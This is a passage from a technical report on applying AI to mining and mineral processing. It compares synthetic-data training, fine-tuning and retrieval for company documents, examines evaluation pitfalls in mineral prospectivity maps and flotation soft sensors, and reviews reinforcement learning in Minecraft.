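*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that ordinary continued pretraining is ineffective on a small collection of documents. It proposes having a language model write a much larger collection based on the originals, then training on that instead. In one such method, EntiGraph, the model lists the people, places and things in a document and writes about how they are related. A report that names 30 minerals, reagents and machines in total gives the model 435 pairs to write about, so even a short report can produce a lot of varied text.

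*Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared four such methods. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on up to 700 million tokens of text derived from 265 long stories, then tested it with multiple-choice questions about the stories. All four methods levelled off and stayed 4.6 per cent below retrieval in relative terms. Training on an equal mix of rewritten documents and questions with explained answers raised accuracy to 67.0 per cent, a relative gain of 2.6 per cent over retrieval. Having the rewriting model focus each document on a particular question increased that gain to 4.4 per cent. The differences are small, since the published figures imply accuracies of about 62 per cent for the older methods, 65 for retrieval and 68 for the best mixture.

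Han and colleagues think that documents mainly supply facts, while questions mainly teach a model how to recall what it has learned. Questions about medical records helped the model learn from rewritten stories, although the records contained no facts about the stories. Questions about the stories helped more, so such questions probably supply some facts too.

The method beat retrieval in five of six cases across two models and three collections (the stories, medical records and financial documents). A company can also combine the trained model with retrieval, which gave a 9.1 per cent relative improvement over retrieval alone.

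The main drawback is the volume of text required. By the researchers' estimate, a 14-billion-parameter model needs 102 times as much text as the original documents contain to match retrieval, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model needs 813 times as much. For the copper company's 10 million tokens, that would be about 1 billion or 8 billion tokens, which another model would have to write before training could start. Whenever a manual changed, the company would have to repeat part of the work.

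Rewriting can also miss facts. *AFCS* (2026) points out that the model doing the rewriting normally decides which facts to mention. It might write 50 versions of a report's summary and never mention a reagent dose in the appendix. *AFCS* instead extracts the facts first and assigns rewriting attempts to each one. That should make the dose more likely to be included, but a fact extracted incorrectly could be repeated in every version.

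### Fine-tuning on questions and answers

In fine-tuning, the training program usually computes the loss only on the answer, so the model isn't trained to reproduce a manual's headings and boilerplate. The company also controls the form of the answers. For example, it can train the model to name the flotation line whenever it gives a pH. Writing 500,000 question-and-answer pairs by hand, at five minutes each, would take about 20 years of full-time work, so developers often have a language model draft them.

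Fine-tuning can work well when many questions follow one pattern. *aLLoyM* fine-tuned a Mistral model on questions about phase diagrams, which show the solids and liquids an alloy forms at each composition and temperature. This substantially improved the model's answers to multiple-choice questions.

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can make it less accurate on facts it already knew. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), researchers trained a model on a mixture of facts it knew and facts it didn't, then tested it on known facts left out of the training examples. Accuracy peaked at 93 per cent in the first pass or two through the training data, while the model was learning how to answer. It fell by about 15 percentage points as the model began to learn the new facts. When the researchers trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed stable, so learning the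 new facts caused the decline.

One possible reason is that the model applies the new answers too widely. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a study in which newly learned answers became more likely even in irrelevant contexts. A model that has just learned that the pH for line 2 is 10.8 might then give the same figure for another company's plant.

*Stick to What You Know* (2026) compares some proposed remedies that keep the training answers close to what the model already knows. That makes sense for teaching a style of answer, but it would remove the facts the copper company wants to add. In the 2025 study, adding a small number of known facts late in training reduced hallucination without removing the new facts, which makes it a more useful option for the company.

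### MiningGPT

Fernando and Demartini (2024), in *MiningGPT*, describe an early attempt to build a specialist mining model from public text rather than company documents. They searched large web collections for 600 mining terms, kept the passages most similar to known mining texts and added about 1,200 university theses, for a total of 121 million tokens. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 to turn the text into about 150,000 question-and-answer pairs, and used LoRA to fine-tune Mistral 7B Instruct, a general model with 7 billion parameters. The project cost less than $200.

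MiningGPT scored 55.5 per cent on the researchers' mining test, compared with 41.2 per cent for the model it was built from. This is a gain of 14 percentage points, or about 35 per cent in relative terms, although the researchers call it a 14 per cent improvement.

The test weakens the result considerably. Its questions came from the same Gemini-written collection as the training examples. To mark an answer, the researchers used another model to convert it and Gemini's reference answer into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that represent their meaning. They counted the answer as correct if the cosine similarity of the lists was above 0.85:

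similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two lists. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Similar embeddings don't guarantee that an answer is correct, because "lime raises the pH" and "lime lowers the pH" share most of their words and may get similar numbers.

A model fine-tuned on Gemini's answers would learn to write like Gemini, which could raise its score even if it learned nothing about mining. Two other results fit this explanation. Llama 3 8B, a stronger model than Mistral 7B on most tests, scored only 35.5 per cent. Training on 30,000 examples, a fifth of the total, produced most of the gain, and the source of the text made little difference, with theses alone giving 52.5 per cent and web text alone 53.3. MiningGPT may well contain more mining knowledge than its parent,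 but this test can't measure how much more.

Current general models have probably made a model like MiningGPT unnecessary for public knowledge. General models from 2024 already did well on the metallurgy exam that Bajan and Lambard used, and GPT-5 beat most students on the mining course. *LightAlloy-Bench* compared 13 general models with three materials models on questions about light alloys, and the general model GPT-4o reasoned most accurately. However, Xiaomi Tech claims in *DeepLight & AgentMat* that its own specialist model beats GPT-4o by about 20 per cent on the same benchmark, which Xiaomi helped to introduce.

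Even the best general model can't have learned a pH that appears only in one plant's private manual. Fernando and Demartini point out that many mining companies don't want to send their data to an outside provider. A company can avoid this by running a small model on its own computers, but it could also run an open general model with retrieval there.

### Retrieval

*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical retrieval system. The system splits documents into passages of about 1,000 tokens that overlap by 300, then computes an embedding for each. When a question arrives, the system computes its embedding and finds the 20 passages whose embeddings are most similar. A second model reads each of these passages together with the question and ranks them again. The top four go into the language model's context.

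The copper company's documents would make about 14,000 such passages. Each question would add some 4,000 tokens to the context, and the model would not need retraining. When line 2 gets a new manual, the company can add it to the index the same day and delete the old one. An engineer can also open the passage an answer came from. By contrast, *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes that knowledge learned in training is expensive to update and difficult to trace to a source. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* calls retrieval the default for businesses that need answers about their own documents.

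Yang and colleagues compared retrieval with training on events from 2024, which happened after the three models they used were pretrained. Each question had four options and required the model to combine several facts.

| Model | No new information | Continued pretraining | Retrieval | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 32% | 65% | 81% |
| Llama 2 7B | 28% | 33% | 67% | 83% |
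| Llama 2 7B Instruct | 33% | 39% | 75% | 88% |

Continued pretraining barely helped, which agrees with the other studies of plain training on original documents. Fine-tuning's lead is less convincing. Different language models wrote the training and test questions, but both worked from the same short passages, so many test questions probably asked about facts that the training questions had covered. The fine-tuned models could also learn what a correct option tends to look like from thousands of examples, while the retrieval system had three. An operator's questions would be less predictable than the ones in this test.

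Mousavi and colleagues made a more even comparison, using the same questions throughout. The figures below average their results for frequent and rare names.

| Model | No new information | Best continued pretraining | Retrieval from all pages | Correct page supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 41% | 49% | 51.5% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 55% | 59% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30% | 41.5% | 50% | 60% |

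Retrieval scored higher than training with every model, even though the researchers chose the training method and pass that scored best. Han and colleagues showed that training can outperform retrieval, but only with at least a hundred times as much text. The copper company should therefore start with retrieval for facts that change, such as doses and pH settings. Training makes more sense for things that stay the same and come up in most questions, such as the company's terminology.

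### How retrieval fails

If the search returns the wrong passage, the model will usually repeat what is in it. For example, the manuals for flotation lines 1 and 2 may be almost identical except for the settings, so their embeddings will be very similar, and a question about line 2 can easily bring up the manual for line 1. The answer will then be wrong, even though it is fluent and cites a real document.

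*Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists further problems with private documents. Cutting them into passages can separate evidence that belongs together, such as a table of doses and the heading that gives the units. A fixed number of passages may not include everything the answer needs. If the search finds each passage 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it finds all three passages needed for a three-part question only 73 per cent of the time.

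Documents can also conflict. Suppose the manual from 2021 gives a pH of 10.8 and a memo from 2025 changes it to 11.2. The older passage may match the question more closely and so get a higher similarity score. If the memo doesn't rank in the top four, the model isn't given the new setting. The company can reduce this risk by recording the date and status of each document and removing those no longer in force. But if two reports disagree because they describe tests on different ores, the engineer needs to see both.

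Finally, a model can misread the right document. When Mousavi and colleagues supplied the correct page, recall was only 58 to 70 per cent, depending on the model and on how common the names were. Some of the shortfall comes from the scoring, which marks down correct answers that are worded differently, and the models were small. Newer and larger models also make mistakes. Radical AI's *LitXBench* (2026) tests whether models can extract 1,426 measurements from 19 papers on alloys, a task much like reading metallurgical reports. The best current models did far better than older extraction systems, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored only about 0.73 and 0.72 on the benchmark's leaderboard, where 1 would be perfect.

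A model may also answer from what it learned in pretraining and ignore the document. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) describes this risk for questions about public documents. The documents were rewritten so that models would have to rely on the text in front of them, and the results were used as training examples. In a plant, the risk is greatest where local practice is unusual. For example, a concentrator that uses seawater may run its flotation tanks below the pH given in textbooks, and a model could replace the manual's figure with the more common one.

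### Whole documents in the context

Putting a whole manual in the model's context removes the need to search it and keeps tables together with their headings. This suits questions that depend on several parts of one document, such as whether the start-up procedure agrees with the alarm settings in an appendix. As with retrieval, the model's parameters don't change, so the model needs the manual again in the next conversation unless another system, such as an agent that keeps notes, carries the information over.

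At a hypothetical price of $2 per million tokens, including a 50,000-token manual with each question adds 10 cents per question, though some providers charge less for text they have processed recently. Doubling the length of the text also roughly quadruples the computation needed for attention. A model that accepts a million tokens could take in only a tenth of the copper company's documents at once.

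*Generation-Augmented Generation* notes that models with long contexts may underuse or misinterpret the relevant part. A company can combine search with long contexts by using search to choose two or three documents and supplying them in full. This avoids most of the damage from cutting up documents, but the search still has to find the right ones.

### Using these models in coal mines

*Large artificial intelligence models for coal mining* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that combine text with images, sound, design data and sensor readings. It reports that systems that answer questions, analyse images and schedule work have led to practical improvements in operational decisions. But it lists many obstacles, including fragmented data, too few labelled examples, limited computing power at the site, incompatible equipment and doubts about whether the benefits justify the cost.

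Fragmented data would hinder all four approaches, because a company can't train a model on a report, or retrieve it, if it is stored only on one engineer's laptop. Limited computing power makes small models more practical, but in Han and colleagues' experiments they needed far more rewritten text than larger models to learn the same facts.

The review also mentions weak causal reasoning, which more documents may not fix. Operators often add lime after recovery drops, so extra lime and low recovery will tend to appear together in a plant's shift reports. A model that is trained on those reports or retrieves them could easily infer that lime lowers recovery.

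## Learning from measurements of ore and plant

A model can learn to estimate recovery from past records that pair measurements, such as the lime dose and the air flow, with the recovery that the laboratory found. It can do this without information on why extra lime and low recovery go together, and it can pick up relationships that nobody has written down and that may hold at only one mine. But the estimates will go wrong if the operators change how they use lime, and they are a poor guide to how much lime to add.

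Companies train models on measurements to estimate where deposits lie and, in flotation plants, to estimate grade or recovery between assays. Exploration models have very few deposits to learn from. A plant that assays its concentrate every two hours collects more than 4,000 results a year, but its ore keeps changing.

### From map layers to probabilities

Mineral prospectivity mapping combines several kinds of geological evidence to rank places by how likely they are to contain undiscovered deposits of a given type. *Bayesian deep learning integration of geophysical and drilling data for 3D prediction* (2026) distinguishes knowledge-driven methods, which apply experts' criteria as PROSPECTOR did, from data-driven methods, which learn how known deposits relate to the evidence.

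A data-driven method divides a region into cells, perhaps a kilometre across, and gives each cell a list of numbers taken from maps and surveys. For lead and zinc deposits in North America and Australia, *GFM4MPM* (2024) used rock type and age, the pull of gravity, how sharply gravity and magnetism change from place to place, and the distance to faults and black shales. A copper model might add the copper content of soil samples.

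Cells with a known deposit get the label 1 and all the others get 0. One of the simplest models, logistic regression, then calculates

ln(odds of a deposit) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where the x's are a cell's measurements and b and the w's are parameters. As in a language model, the penalty is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the correct label.

In the PROSPECTOR example, finding the alteration mineral multiplied the odds by 20, and failing to find it multiplied them by 0.41. Logistic regression would express both effects with a single weight of about 3.9, because 20/0.41 is about 49 and ln 49 is 3.9. Training fits all the weights at once, so two minerals that always occur together split the weight between them. This avoids the double counting that PROSPECTOR's builders had to watch for. Neural networks can also learn combinations, such as a magnetic signal that matters only near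 a fault.

### What a good map looks like when deposits are rare

Suppose a region of 10,000 cells holds 20 deposits. A model flags the 500 cells it rates most likely to hold a deposit, and those cells contain 16 of the 20.

| | Deposit | No deposit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 484 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 9,496 | 9,500 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The model finds 80 per cent of the deposits, but only 3.2 per cent of the cells it flags contain one. That is 16 times the 0.2 per cent expected from picking cells at random. An exploration company could ignore 95 per cent of the region and miss only four deposits. Because most flagged cells contain no deposit, the company should run cheap checks, such as soil samples, before paying for drilling.

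Overall accuracy is misleading here, because the model classifies 95.1 per cent of the cells correctly, while a model that flagged nothing would classify 99.8 per cent correctly. Researchers therefore often report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen deposit gets a higher score than a randomly chosen place without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If the only scores are "flagged" and "not flagged", and ties count as half, the AUC in this example is 0.88, even though 97 per cent of the model's flags are wrong.

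The share of correct flags also depends on how common deposits are in the test area. *Korzhinskii-Net* (2026) tested models on Russian ore provinces where between 4 and 32 per cent of cells held deposits. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, 89 per cent of the flags from the model in the example would be correct in an area where 32 per cent of cells held deposits.

### Why test scores come out too high

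Twenty deposits are too few for a precise test. Finding 16 of them is consistent with a true detection rate from about 56 to 94 per cent. Reporting the best of several models tested on the same 20 deposits also tends to overstate performance, because the best score is partly luck. Picking the best of ten training passes has the same problem. Many areas have even fewer deposits. *Korzhinskii-Net* excluded one province, Natalka, because it had only two usable deposit cells.

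The barren labels are also unreliable, since nobody has drilled most of those cells. This can make a good model look worse than it is. If ten of the 484 false alarms were really undiscovered deposits, 5.2 per cent of the flags would be right instead of 3.2. Using undrilled cells can also inflate the score, because known deposits are in explored areas and randomly chosen cells often aren't. A model can then separate the two by learning signs of exploration, such as a high density of samples, which doesn't help anyone find a new deposit.

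In *MineTRACE*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared easier and harder tests of the same system. They built it for eight metals in Western Australia, using 9.35 million assays, geophysical and geological maps, and 3,420 known mines and deposits. In each test, the system had to rank 30 deposits above 200 other locations, which were either random places or known sites of other metals. Separately, they fitted the system in the south of the state and tested it in the north.

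| AUC | Against random places | Against sites of other metals | Fitted in south, tested in north |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 0.861 | 0.629 | 0.576 |
| Gold | 0.925 | 0.820 | 0.730 |
| Nickel | 0.990 | 0.946 | 0.917 |
| Manganese | 0.802 | 0.745 | 0.257 |
| Average of all eight | 0.919 | 0.810 | 0.684 |

Copper's score of 0.576 could easily be chance, because with so few sites the margin of error is about 0.11 either way. Manganese scored far below 0.5, so the patterns from the south mostly pointed away from the deposits in the north. Nickel still scored well, perhaps because its deposits in the state usually occur in or above rocks that are unusually rich in magnesium and easy to recognise in either region.

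Scores also rise when neighbouring cells are divided between the training and test data, a problem researchers call spatial leakage. An ore body and the altered rock around it can cover several cells with nearly the same measurements. If one of these cells is in the training data and the next is in the test data, the model only has to recognise a near copy.

Jeevankumar, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Wrapper for Uncertainty Modelling in Sparse Geological Data*, measured how much testing on samples close to the training samples raises accuracy. They used 9,473 drill samples from South Australia, and a neural network had to identify six rock types from the amounts of nine elements. Its accuracy, averaged over the rock types, was 62.0 per cent when the samples were split at random and 39.8 per cent when whole areas were held out for testing. Guessing would give 16.7 per cent, so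 about half of the network's gain over guessing came from having seen nearby samples. The network didn't have the coordinates, so it must have relied on the similar chemistry of those samples. Finding deposits is a different task from identifying rocks, but deposits also occur in clusters, so random splits may exaggerate accuracy there too.

Some newer work guards against this. *GeoCFM* (2026) cut the map into large tiles, set a fifth of them aside for testing and discarded any patch that crossed a boundary between training and test tiles. It also trained the model only on known mineral occurrences, so it didn't have to label unexplored ground as barren.

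The most convincing test uses deposits found after the training data ended. Zhang and colleagues used a system built from data that ended in 2021–2022 to score six gold discoveries that companies announced between 2023 and 2025. Five of the six ranked in the top 13 per cent of the state, and the other ranked near the 65th percentile. If the scores were random, at least five would rank that high only about once in 5,000 tries.

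But 13 per cent of Western Australia is about 325,000 square kilometres, larger than Italy, and gold companies don't choose their drilling sites at random. A map that favoured well-known gold regions might do about as well. One discovery, Mustang, was 53 kilometres from the nearest catalogued gold deposit, and the assays around it were weak. Its fairly high score came partly from gravity measurements and suitable rocks, but also from its position in the Yilgarn Craton, a block of ancient crust with many gold mines.

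### KoBold's copper in Zambia

The best-known discovery attributed to this kind of software is Mingomba, a copper deposit in northern Zambia. KoBold Metals, a Californian exploration company whose backers include a fund chaired by Bill Gates, announced it in February 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that KoBold's president, Josh Goldman, called the deposit "extraordinary" and compared it with Kakula, a large copper mine across the border in the Democratic Republic of Congo. According to InvestMETS's *New investors take KoBold backing to $1b*, KoBold claims about 247 million tonnes of ore with an average grade of 3.64 per cent, which would contain about 9 million tonnes of copper. That grade is six times that of the ore this report followed earlier from hillside to cathode.

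KoBold bought into a known deposit, then called the Lubambe Extension Project. Mining Technology reported that KoBold agreed to pay the owners of the neighbouring Lubambe mine $115 million for a majority stake and to spend another $35 million on exploration. The claim about AI is therefore narrower than some headlines suggest. Semafor's *AI-driven copper mine in Zambia breaks ground* (2026) reports that AI helped to find "a previously unknown concentrated copper ore deposit on the site."

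*The Mingomba High-Grade Copper Discovery*, by Caers, gives the most detailed account of how software helped find the deposit. Companies had drilled near the rich ore since the 1950s. Software searched the existing data for unusual patterns, without a description of what a deposit looks like, and identified a promising zone. Specialists in this type of deposit then proposed several hypotheses about the faults and the chemical changes in the rock. The team used these hypotheses to generate tens of thousands of 3D models of the deposit. A planning program called Intelligent Prospector used the models to choose the drilling sites that would reduce uncertainty most.

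Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. At one site, 90 per cent of the models based on the first hypothesis predict rich ore, compared with 10 per cent of those based on the second. Finding rich ore there would change the odds from even to 9 to 1 in favour of the first. At another site, both sets of models predict rich ore half the time, so the result of drilling there would not change the odds. Holes on a regular grid are placed without regard to how well each site would distinguish between the hypotheses.

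The program can only consider hypotheses that somebody has proposed. Jeevankumar and colleagues describe a survey that never sampled the barren granite beside an ore body. Every model fitted to that survey wrongly extends the ore into the granite. Because the models agree, a program that looks for disagreement between them would have no reason to drill there.

Caers, of Stanford University, helped develop Intelligent Prospector, so his account isn't independent. He writes that about eight months of drilling were enough to measure the rich part of the deposit with confidence, but he doesn't compare this with the time a regular grid would have taken. InvestMETS calls details of the project "extremely thin on the ground" and gives KoBold's own figure of about 50,000 metres of drilling. That is enough for roughly 30 vertical holes to the planned mine's depth of about 1,700 metres. Ajao, in *KoBold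 Metals uses AI to hunt Africa's critical minerals*, also notes that the figures come from the company.

KoBold has since begun building the $2.3 billion mine, according to Miningmx's *KoBold breaks ground on giant Zambia copper mine* (2026). It started before completing the engineering studies and has never brought a mine into production. Miningmx's *KoBold starts development of Zambia copper project* gives the early 2030s as the target for first production. Spending on that scale suggests that the company is confident about the ore, but it is little evidence of how much the software contributed, because experienced geologists with the same drilling budget might have found the rich zone too. A fair test would compare the software with geologists on similar deposits or, as with PROSPECTOR, count the software's misses as well as its hits.

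### Estimating grade from froth

Laboratory results for samples from a flotation plant typically arrive one to two hours late, according to Lu, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Interaction Fusion-Based Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Method*. By then, a large plant has treated thousands of tonnes more ore. A soft sensor is a program that provides an estimate in the meantime, using quantities that are quicker to measure.

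A camera above a flotation tank can provide quick measurements. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) describes FrothSense+, a commercial system that lights and films the froth and estimates its speed, colour, texture and bubble sizes. The developers trained its image analysis on large amounts of data and checked it against laboratory results. A big plant can have 100 or more tanks, so cameras can monitor far more froth than an operator can.

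Researchers train a network to predict the grade of concentrate from images of the froth, pairing each image with an assay of the concentrate from the same moment. Lu and colleagues use two networks in parallel. One detects fine detail, such as bubble texture, and the other detects patterns across the whole image. A third network combines their outputs into an estimate of the grade.

Other soft sensors use only plant measurements. *FGHA Net* estimates recovery in iron-ore flotation this way. Its root-mean-square error on test data, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large errors, was 0.0115, and its R² was 0.845. R² compares the model with a baseline that always predicts the average:

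R² = 1 − (model's error)² / (baseline's error)²

The baseline's error must therefore have been 0.0115/√0.155, or about 0.029. If the researchers expressed recovery as a fraction, the model was typically off by 1.1 percentage points and the baseline by 2.9.

Always predicting the average is a weak baseline, though. An operator could instead assume that recovery is the same as in the last laboratory result. If successive results had a correlation of 0.9, which is plausible for a steady plant, that assumption would give an error of about 0.013. The model would then be only slightly better than a method that needs no training.

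Leakage can happen in time as well as in space. If a camera takes 60 images for every hourly assay and researchers split the images at random, almost every test image will share its hour and assay with images in the training data. Holding out whole weeks of production gives a fairer test.

### When the ore changes

Suppose a soft sensor has learned from ore with little pyrite that thick, brassy froth means a concentrate with 27 per cent copper. The mine then moves to a part of the pit with more pyrite, some of which floats. Pyrite is also brassy, so the froth looks much the same, but the concentrate now holds only 22 per cent copper. The soft sensor still reports about 27. If the smelter requires 25 per cent, the operator may think there is room to skim more froth, which would lower the grade further.

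The next assay should reveal the problem, although a metallurgist might at first suspect a bad sample. A simple correction is to subtract the average of the recent errors from each new estimate. If the last three estimates were 27, 27 and 26 per cent and the assays were 22, 21 and 22, the average error is 5 percentage points, so an estimate of 27 becomes 22. This works as long as the error stays roughly constant, but it doesn't show whether the error came from a change in the ore or a splash on the camera.

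Operators often know why a model's estimates are wrong and have written the reason in the shift log. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (Zong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to read these logs and maintenance records at the start of each new period of operation. The language model assessed whether the error was likely to be a constant offset, a wrong scale, a change in the feed, a faster or slower response, or a new relationship between the plant's state and the quantity being estimated. A separate program turned this assessment into a limited correction and revised it as measurements and late laboratory results came in. When the evidence was weak, the program returned to the original estimate.

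Zong and colleagues tested this method on thickening, which removes water from slurry, and on a simulated penicillin fermentation. The method reduced the average error by more than 20 per cent when conditions had changed greatly. That is useful, but an error of 5 points could still be nearly 4 afterwards. The method also depends on people recording what they know, and they can't record the extra pyrite if they haven't noticed it.

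A soft sensor can indicate how far to trust its estimates by giving a range with each one, as Lu and colleagues' system does. To set the range, the system finds past cases with similar froth and checks how far the estimates were from the assays. If the estimates were off by less than 1.2 points in nine of the ten most similar cases, a 90 per cent range would extend about 1.2 points either side of the new estimate. After the change to the pyrite-rich ore, however, the most similar cases would all come from the old ore, so the range would stay narrow even though the estimate was 5 points too high. Lu and colleagues suggest recalibrating regularly with recent assays, for example once per shift.

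### Where written rules still help

Written knowledge can partly make up for scarce measurements. MineTRACE already combines the two, with people choosing which elements count as signs of each metal and the fitting procedure setting the weights.

*Fusing Domain Knowledge, LLMs, and GIS* (Chen, 2025) gives examples of handwritten rules for sorting nearly 30,000 rock samples into 42 types of deposit. A sample suggests porphyry copper if it contains more than 200 parts per million of copper, 10 parts per million of molybdenum and 2 per cent potassium. The copper threshold is only a thirtieth of the 0.6 per cent grade of typical ore. Another rule covers skarns, deposits that form where hot fluids react with rocks such as limestone. A sample can satisfy it by containing more than 5 per cent calcium, but pure limestone is about 40 per cent calcium, so any ordinary limestone would pass. A rule like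 that would cause many false alarms in an expert system, but here it only adds a yes-or-no column to the data, and training determines how much the column counts.

Writing rules by hand is as slow now as it was for PROSPECTOR. *Enhancing Neuro-Symbolic AI for Mineral Prediction via LLM-Guided Knowledge Integration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to extract descriptions of deposit types from geology textbooks. It converts the descriptions into numbers and gives them, with the chemical measurements, to a decision tree, a model that sorts samples through a series of tests on their values. The paper calls this combination neuro-symbolic because it joins learning with written knowledge.

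Reported accuracy is significantly higher than with chemistry alone, even for deposit types with only three to five samples. This makes sense in principle, because five samples can't show which of many elements matter for a rare deposit type, but a textbook may state it.

The size of the gain is harder to trust. Each sample received the numbers for "its corresponding deposit type", which is also what the tree had to predict. Chen's slides describe matching the textbook knowledge to the labels in the data set. If the test samples' numbers also came from their labels, the model's inputs included a version of the answer, which a geologist would not have for a new, unlabelled rock.

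A later study is less open to this objection. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Neuro-Symbolic Modeling for Mineral Prospectivity Mapping*, linked descriptions of 87 types of deposit to the rocks on a geological map, which are there whether or not anyone has found ore. They also tested the model on separate areas to limit spatial leakage. Around CUMO, a porphyry copper and molybdenum district in Idaho, using the descriptions improved early targeting. They helped most when searching for places with high levels of both metals, and when the model could flag only a small area. Results from one district are not enough to show how well the method works elsewhere.

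In a plant, the written knowledge can be an equation. Nasiri, Iqbal and Särkkä (2024), in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Grade Prediction in Froth Flotation*, trained networks to estimate the gold grade of concentrate while also respecting standard equations of flotation. On simulated data, these networks predicted better than ones trained on data alone. The general method adds a second penalty to the training objective:

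loss = (estimated grade − assay)² + λ × (violation of the equation)²

where λ sets how much the equation counts. The copper balance behind the two-product formula shows how this can work. In the earlier example, a tonne of feed contained 8 kg of copper and produced 28.9 kg of concentrate, and the tailings held 0.08 per cent copper. If a network estimated the concentrate at 28 per cent copper, the concentrate and tailings together would contain about 8.9 kg, more than went in. The second penalty would push the estimate down towards 25 per cent. Copper has to balance whatever the ore, so this check still works after the mine reaches the pyrite, as long as the plant continues to measure the feed, the tailings and the amount of concentrate correctly.

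## Learning by trial and error

A soft sensor estimates the grade of a concentrate, but the operator still decides how much air and lime to use. A system that made those decisions itself could try a setting, measure the recovery and choose a better setting next time. Reinforcement learning stores what the system learns in the model's parameters, where it remains after the trial ends. A trained language model can also learn from its attempts without changing its parameters, but only while the results remain in its context or in notes it has written and can reread.

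Most of the evidence here comes from games, where a failed attempt has almost no consequences. Two of the games include simplified mining and smelting.

### The reinforcement learning loop

In the video game Minecraft, a player who wants a diamond must first make a series of tools. The player cuts wood, makes a wooden pickaxe and uses it to dig stone for a better pickaxe and a furnace. The furnace smelts iron ore into iron for a third pickaxe, which is hard enough to dig out diamonds deep underground. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions at 20 per second. Each game takes place in a new, randomly generated world, so memorising a route doesn't help.

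In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) trained a system called DreamerV3 to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. At each step, the system receives an image of the view ahead, a count of the items it is carrying and a few numbers such as its health, and then picks an action. In each game, it gets a reward of 1 the first time it obtains each of 12 items, which range from a log to a diamond and include iron ore, a furnace and an iron ingot.

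DreamerV3 has three main parts, all neural networks. The world model predicts what will happen after an action, including any reward. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come from a given situation, and the actor chooses the actions. While the system plays, the training program stores what happens and uses it to improve the world model. The actor also practises on sequences of about 15 steps that the world model predicts, so it gets far more practice than the game alone provides.

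The actor's objective is the return, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is 0.997. A reward 100 steps away counts for 74 per cent of its value, and one 1,200 steps (one minute) away counts for less than 3 per cent. At the start of a game, a diamond 20 minutes away adds almost nothing to the return. The actor therefore has to learn the route to the diamond from nearer rewards, such as the one for the first log.

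As an invented example, suppose the actor is facing a tree and the critic estimates a return of 0.40. In one predicted sequence, the actor hits the tree until a log drops, and the return is 0.90. Because this is 0.50 above the estimate, training makes those actions more likely. If the actor wanders off and the return is 0.10, training makes wandering off less likely. Reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check works similarly, but often uses the average score of several attempts instead of the critic's estimate.

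The researchers did not program DreamerV3 with the order of the steps, but they chose which items earned a reward, and their list closely follows the route to a diamond. They also simplified the controls so that a single action makes a pickaxe, whereas a human player has to arrange the materials on a grid with a mouse.

### Three ways to a diamond

Hafner and colleagues trained ten copies of DreamerV3 for 100 million steps each, or about 1,400 hours of play. All ten found at least one diamond during training, while three other reinforcement learning methods never found any. At the end of training, however, only 0.4 per cent of DreamerV3's games produced a diamond.

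These two results are compatible because each copy played many games. A game lasted at most 30 minutes, so 100 million steps amounts to at least 2,800 games. If one game in 500 produced a diamond, the chance of finding none in 2,800 games would be about 0.4 per cent.

VPT, an earlier system from OpenAI, first learned from human play. OpenAI paid contractors to play Minecraft for about 2,500 hours while a program recorded the screen, keyboard and mouse. It used these recordings to train a model that guesses a player's actions from video alone, and applied that model to 270,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the web. VPT then learned to imitate the players in those videos. After another 194,000 hours (about 22 years) of its own play with reinforcement learning, it could obtain diamonds and make diamond pickaxes.

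VPT got much less far by imitation alone. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) found that the version that had not practised in the game made sticks in 53 per cent of games and rarely got further.

The same paper introduced Dreamer 4, which learned from the contractors' recordings and never played the game during training. Its world model learned to predict the next video frames from the player's actions. The actor first learned to imitate the contractors and then practised inside the world model. In 1,000 one-hour test games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90 per cent of the time and an iron pickaxe 29 per cent of the time. It found diamonds in seven games (0.7 per cent), so the true rate could be from about 0.3 to 1.4 per cent.

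| System | Human play used | Own play in the game | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, imitation only | 2,500 hours recorded, 270,000 hours of web video | None | Sticks in 53% of games |
| VPT with reinforcement learning | The same | 194,000 hours | Diamonds and diamond pickaxes |
| DreamerV3 | None | 1,400 hours | Diamonds in 0.4% of games |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,500 hours recorded | None | Diamonds in 0.7% of games |

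The two diamond rates don't show that Dreamer 4 is better than DreamerV3, because Dreamer 4 had twice as long per game and, during the tests, the researchers gave it a fixed sequence of goals leading to the diamond. But it had to use an ordinary mouse and keyboard and got no list of the items it was carrying.

Practice inside the world model seems to have improved results a lot over imitation alone. The benefit was greatest for the items that were hardest to get. The researchers also trained a version of Gemma 3, a general model that can process images, to imitate the contractors. It made an iron pickaxe in only 11 per cent of games, although its earlier training had used far more data and computing power than Dreamer 4's.

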